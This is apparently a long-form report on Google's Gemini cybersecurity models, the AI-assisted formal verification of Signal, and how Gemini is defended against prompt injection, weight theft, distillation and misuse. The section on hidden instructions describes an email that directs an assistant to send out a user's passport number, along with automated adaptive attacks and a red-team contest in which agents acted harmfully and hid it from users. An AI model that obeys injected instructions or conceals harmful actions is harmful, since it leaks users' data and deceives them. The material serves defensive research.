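Google's result on CyberGym, a public test, is harder to interpret. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built its 1,507 tasks from real vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had found in C and C++ programs. Google let CodeMender call Flash Cyber up to five times for each final answer and compared the result with other companies' self-reported scores. Google had also used more than ten years of OSS-Fuzz results to choose high-quality vulnerabilities for training. Popa and Flynn did not say whether those in CyberGym had been excluded from the training data.

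Google also reported that its cloud vulnerability team used the model on Google's own systems and, in two hours, found remote code execution flaws in public interfaces and a memory flaw in a sensitive service. Google said the model then wrote an exploit that worked every time and got past two standard defences. One shuffles the layout of memory so that attackers cannot predict addresses, and the other stops a program from running code in memory it can write to. Such an exploit can help defenders show that a repair is urgent, but attackers could also use it to break in.

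### Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and Chrome

Google announced the next version in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* and said it had prioritized fixing vulnerabilities over exploiting them during development. The new model solved 47.2% of tasks on the first attempt in CWE-Bench, a patching test run by Collinear, an outside company. A leading competitor scored 47.8%, but Google's model was much cheaper. In Google's own test of finding flaws in 20 programming languages, Google's model succeeded more than 70% of the time.

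The same announcement says Chrome's security team found that 3.8 Flash Cyber produced 2.6 times as many correct patches for Chrome vulnerabilities as the best commercial models, which are much larger. Google gave only the ratio, not the number of correct patches or how many reached users.

Google's use of AI in Chrome has gone beyond experiments. By July, the company was using CodeMender with Flash Cyber to find and fix vulnerabilities in Chrome, Android, YouTube and its cloud and advertising systems. But the published figures don't show what share of Chrome's security repairs AI now writes.

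Wiz, a security company that Google owns, tested 3.8 Flash Cyber on its own benchmark of simulated attacks. Wiz reported that the model found 7.5% to 9.7% more of the flaws than other leading models, at less than half the cost.

### Gemini 4 Carbon's scores

Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, announced the model of that name on 28 October. It is a large general-purpose model with strong cybersecurity skills. Google DeepMind published the model's scores on three security tests next to those of Gemini 4 Argon and several rivals. In *Gemini 4 Carbon pairs automated patching with exploits*, O'Shei (2026) matched each test to a stage of the work.

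| Test | What it measures | Carbon | Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Finding vulnerabilities | 88.2% | 83.4% | 85.4% | – |
| ExploitGym | Exploiting them | 54.8% | 42.0% | 42.4% | 34.5% |
| CWE-bench | Patching them | 71.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% |

Carbon leads on all three. It beats Argon by 3 points at patching and almost 13 at exploitation. Google may have prioritized repair when it trained the Flash Cyber models, but its general-purpose models are improving faster at attack than at repair, at least on these tests.

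The patching score has the best outside support. SmartArena's *Gemini 4 Carbon má posilniť kyberobranu. Čo skutočne dokazujú jeho rekordné výsledky?* (2026) found Carbon's 71% score on the CWE-bench leaderboard. That score is far above the 47.2% Google reported for 3.8 Flash Cyber, although a change in the test could explain part of the difference.

Google measured Carbon's published scores with the guardrails off, according to The Culled Criterion's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026). Ordinary customers might therefore find that the model refuses some of the tasks it was tested on. Kovacs's *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (2026) reports that Google first limited Carbon to selected defenders, then opened it to paying developers and businesses on 10 November.

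A newer model, Gemini 4 Neon, has since scored 90.5% on SEC-bench Pro and 70.7% on version 2 of CWE-Bench, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.1%.

### What Carbon's agents proved about Signal

Even after a good patch, the code may have another flaw nearby. Formal verification can rule out whole classes of flaws. Researchers state mathematically what a program must always do, then prove that it does so for every possible input. The method has usually been too slow and expensive for ordinary software.

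On 10 November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that DeepMind had applied it to libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Neither Flynn nor Popa co-wrote the technical report, but Charles Sutton, one of CodeMender's contributors, did.

In the system that *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes, one agent helps people write the specification, a precise statement of what the code must guarantee. A team of other agents, which ran on Carbon, then looks for proofs in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's small central checker confirms every step.

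The proofs cover the two main parts of a Signal conversation. In the opening handshake, two people's devices agree on a secret key using a method meant to withstand quantum computers. The "Triple Ratchet" then keeps changing the keys as the two people exchange messages. The agents proved that the handshake keeps its key secret and confirms each party's identity. They also proved that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages, and that the conversation can become secure again after a theft.

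Many earlier proofs about encryption dealt with a protocol's design, but programmers can still make mistakes when turning a sound design into code. DeepMind's agents worked on the machine code, the instructions the processor runs, so their proofs also cover errors the compiler might introduce. Chaudhuri and colleagues say these are the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol.

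The project took four weeks and produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. Lean checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them all. People do have to trust about 26,000 lines (0.4% of the total), which contain the specification and a description of how the processor behaves. If those lines are wrong, the agents may have correctly proved the wrong thing. According to DeepMind's account in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), human experts reviewed every specification, and the agents flagged about 1% of the code for a second look.

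The researchers also ran the system on older versions of Signal with known vulnerabilities. It identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not meet the specification. This check is valuable because a specification that was too loose would have let the faulty code through. The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the current code they examined.

That code was only part of libsignal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the agents verified a small test program that uses the library for one-to-one messaging. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists group chats, the phone apps and key generation among the parts they did not verify. The proofs also do not address side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes. WhatsApp uses the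 same protocol, but the proofs do not cover its software.

DeepMind published the specification and the proofs, so outsiders can rerun the checker and examine the assumptions. They cannot check the V8 results or Chrome's patching ratio this way.

Anthropic was doing similar work. Less than three weeks earlier, its *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and had found bugs there that had gone undetected for years.

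## How is Gemini protected against hidden instructions, theft and misuse?

Google protects Gemini with measures including training, filters, access rules and monitoring. These have to work against strangers who plant instructions in what Gemini reads, thieves who want the model, and customers who want help attacking someone else. They are less certain than the Signal proofs, which were possible because people could specify exactly what the code had to do. Nobody can yet write such a specification for a language model.

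### Instructions hidden in an email

Suppose someone asks an email assistant to summarise their messages, and a stranger has sent one telling the assistant to find the user's passport number and send it to an outside address. The assistant receives the user's request and the stranger's message as one stream of text, so it may follow the stranger's instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker puts the instruction in something the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, instead of prompting the model directly. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user tries to make the model break its rules.

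In May 2025, DeepMind researchers, including Flynn, published their method for testing Gemini against such attacks. They gave Gemini tools for reading and sending email and put private details earlier in the conversation. A simulated attacker could send the user an email. An attack succeeded if Gemini, while handling that email, sent the private details to the attacker.

The researchers automated their attacks. In some, a second language model wrote the email and revised it based on Gemini's responses until it worked. Another attack added random words to the end of a plain request and kept any that made Gemini more likely to comply.

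The team first tried defences that leave the model unchanged. One, called spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's words. Another has the model check its own answer for signs of manipulation. Both helped against a fixed set of attacks but did much worse once the attacking program could adjust its attacks to get past them. Real attackers can do the same, because anyone can open a Gemini account, so a defence tested only against a fixed set of attacks may look much stronger than it is.

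DeepMind then used adversarial training. It generated attack emails and trained Gemini to ignore their hidden instructions and carry on with the user's task. Under the attack that had worked best, Gemini 2.0 Flash leaked the data in 98% of 500 test scenarios, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the new training, leaked it in 54%. Under the random-words attack, the rate fell from 67% to 4%. But the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro still leaked the data in more than 60% of scenarios under two of the three attacks. The two generations also differ in other ways, so the training may not explain all of the improvement.

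Google built five more defences around the model. Classifiers scan incoming material for malicious instructions, and the prompt reminds Gemini to stick to the user's task. Google's software strips out suspicious links and formatting that could leak data through a web address. Gemini asks users to confirm risky actions, and Google notifies them when it has blocked an attack.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a three-week public contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models acting as agents, such as email assistants, shopping bots and coding agents. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. About 3% of attempts succeeded, and no model resisted every attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable, at 8.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the least, at 0.5%.

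The paper on the contest (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and two government institutes, but none from Google. That is a reason for some care with the ranking, though a gap this large is hard to dismiss given the number of attempts. The contest used simulated tasks rather than Google's own products, so its results are probably little evidence of how well the five extra defences work. Its percentages are also not comparable with DeepMind's, because Gray Swan counted individual attempts by people, whereas DeepMind counted scenarios in which a program eventually found a working attack.

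### Keeping commands and data apart

In March 2025, researchers at Google, DeepMind and ETH Zurich described a design called CaMeL, which assumes that a model will sometimes fall for an injection and limits what can happen next. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in his last email:

1. One model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds Bob's email, extracts the document's name, fetches the document and sends it to Bob.
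2. A second model reads the email and extracts the name. It has no tools, so it cannot send anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
4. Before each action, the software checks a security policy, such as a rule that a document may go only to people who already have access to it.

A hidden instruction in the email to send every file to a stranger may corrupt the second model's output, but that model cannot add a step to the program. At worst, it can return the wrong document name, and the policy check may catch that too.

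This protection is stronger than adversarial training because it does not depend on the model recognising an attack, but it made the assistant somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a public set of tasks for AI agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. The design also does not suit some requests, such as "do whatever my manager's email asks", because the assistant cannot plan the steps before reading the email. Someone also has to write the policies, and users who face too many requests for approval may start clicking "yes" without reading them. CaMeL also does not stop an attacker from distorting a summary that the user then believes.

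The newest model family, Gemini 4, came out after Gray Swan's contest, so the 8.5% figure does not apply to it. Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon added real-time screening. According to the company, training makes Gemini refuse most crude, single-message jailbreaks, so attackers now spread a request over several messages, make up earlier dialogue or hide instructions in material the model retrieves. Future AGI sells protective software for AI systems, so it has an interest in the problem, but its description fits DeepMind's finding that attackers adapt.

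### What happens if someone steals the model

People who use Gemini over the internet reach it through Google's servers, where Google can screen their requests, look for abuse and close their accounts. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of those checks, and Google cannot patch or recall the stolen copy. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests offers little protection either, because the thief can train it further until it stops refusing.

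Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm if nobody took precautions. For each, it recommends a level of security for AI developers to apply to the model's weights.

| What the model can do | Recommended security level |
|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ |
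| Give enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe harm | 2+ |
| Substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm | 2+ |
| Speed up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate | 3 |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

The numbers come from a five-level scale by RAND, an American research organisation. Each level describes the attackers that a lab's security should withstand. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 covers professional hackers making opportunistic attacks. Level 3 covers crime syndicates and insiders, level 4 covers routine operations by leading state hackers, and level 5 covers the most capable states' top-priority operations.

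Google added level 2+, which builds on RAND's level 2 with protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. The extra measures may include background checks, a dedicated insider-threat team, round-the-clock incident response and exercises that imitate advanced hacking groups.

The choice of level 2+ for cyber capabilities is debatable. Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks. But it thinks the harm to innovation from higher security would probably outweigh the benefit, because automated defences and changes in society could limit the damage from a theft. That depends on defenders adapting quickly enough. Google has itself been a victim of theft, in Operation Aurora.

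### What Google discloses about its security

The framework does not say which security level Google meets today. It says that Google's security "may commonly exceed" the recommended baselines and that the company uses penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into its systems. Google has good reasons not to publish the details of its defences, but stating an overall level would reveal much less.

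Outsiders would have trouble checking even that, because Google follows the RAND report's goals for each level but not its lists of concrete measures. Google's choice is defensible, since RAND warned against treating those lists as a compliance regime.

Google can also accept less than the recommended level if it judges its security adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. Heavy security does little good if an equally capable model is easy to steal elsewhere. But this rule can also let one company justify weak security by pointing to another's. Google says its recommendations will work only if the whole field adopts them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies and lists weight security among their common elements, but this doesn't show that the companies protect weights equally well.

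Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating some parts of the work. If that is right, Argon had probably not reached the capability for which the framework recommends level 3.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) is a review by a member of GovAI, a research group on AI governance. The reviewer welcomes the move from level 2 to 2+ but objects mainly that Google still relies on its own judgment. The framework commits Google to involving outside experts "as needed" but doesn't specify when, in what role or with what information. It also doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The reviewer notes that Anthropic has promised outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions, and suggests that Google publish similar reports.

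Google does not appear to have answered the review directly, but its October report on Argon runs to more than 90 pages and covers independent testing for weapons, cyber and manipulation risks. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its safety documentation, then issued a six-page document that AI governance expert Kevin Bankston called "meager". Fortune reported that Google denied breaking its commitments and promised a fuller technical report. Google has become more open about what its models can do, but testing a model's abilities does not show how well the company guards its weights.

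Securing a model's weights also does not prevent distillation, in which someone asks the model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The resulting imitation may lack some of the original's abilities, and it may also lack its refusals. Distillation requires only accounts and money, so the useful defences are usage limits, detection of suspicious patterns and account bans.

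### The Fairwind Program

Flynn (2026) announced the Fairwind Program on 2 September 2026 in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. The program gives chosen organisations early access to Google's most capable security models, beginning with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber inside CodeMender. Google gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and energy networks, and makers of widely used technology. The program already had more than 650 partners.

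According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Members may use the models for dual-use work, meaning tasks that could serve attack as well as defence, but only for defensive purposes or academic research. Permitted tasks include analysing malware and simulating attacks with the target's permission. Members also have to:

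- limit access to their own cybersecurity, incident response and penetration testing teams;
- use login checks that resist phishing;
- track which employees use the models and how;
- keep the access to themselves, without sharing or reselling it.

These rules matter more than usual because Google later gave vetted defenders a model without its cyber guardrails, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026). A criminal who took over one member's account could gain a very capable hacking assistant. More than 650 organisations are involved, and Google depends heavily on each one to protect its own accounts and watch its own staff.

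### How much of a head start do defenders get?

Flynn argued that early access gives defenders an "adaptation window" to harden their systems before attackers can exploit the new capabilities. He said CodeMender could produce patches in minutes, compared with weeks for manual work.

The Gemini 4 releases show how long that window was. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the first model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September. The same day, AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was withholding it from the public for the time being. According to Future AGI, Google made it generally available to developers on 13 October, the day Dragan and Popa published their post on its safeguards. Google followed the same pattern with Gemini 4 Carbon.

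| Model | Announced for vetted defenders | Opened to paying developers | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October | 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | 10 November | 13 days |

Thirteen days is enough time to scan a lot of code and write patches, but it is short for everyone who uses the software to test and install them. Project Zero's deadline for fixes is 90 days. Google said Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). Hospitals cannot always take their systems offline at short notice.

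Defenders' advantage may in practice last longer than 13 days, because vetted defenders can use the models without cyber guardrails while ordinary customers face restrictions. But it ends if attackers get around those restrictions or find a similar model elsewhere. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about the same as Argon at exploiting vulnerabilities, so Google alone does not control how long the advantage lasts. Flynn's argument is sound in principle, but in the two releases the advantage depends mostly on the guardrails.

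### Should companies decide who gets access?

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, objects that AI companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough, often with profit in mind. Under the proposal, government agencies would define hazard levels for AI, as they do for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners would work inside the companies while important decisions were being made, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties.

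This objection applies to Fairwind even though Google's terms look sensible. Google builds the models, judges their danger, chooses who may use them without guardrails and sells the service they run on. Applicants must apply through a Google Cloud account team, so the security program is also a way to win customers. A government system would reduce that conflict of interest, but it might struggle to keep up with new models. The proposal gives agencies six months to publish the hazard levels, and Google released several new models with strong cyber skills between July and November 2026. Rules that set standards in advance, without requiring officials to approve each user, would avoid some of the delay.

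Some of the people who most need access are also likely to find it hardest to get. A volunteer project such as FFmpeg may not have the internal security team the terms require. Flynn noted that any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender with publicly available models. Google's charitable arm has also put $36 million into 35 American cyber clinics, which have given free hands-on help to more than 1,250 hospitals, school districts and local utilities.
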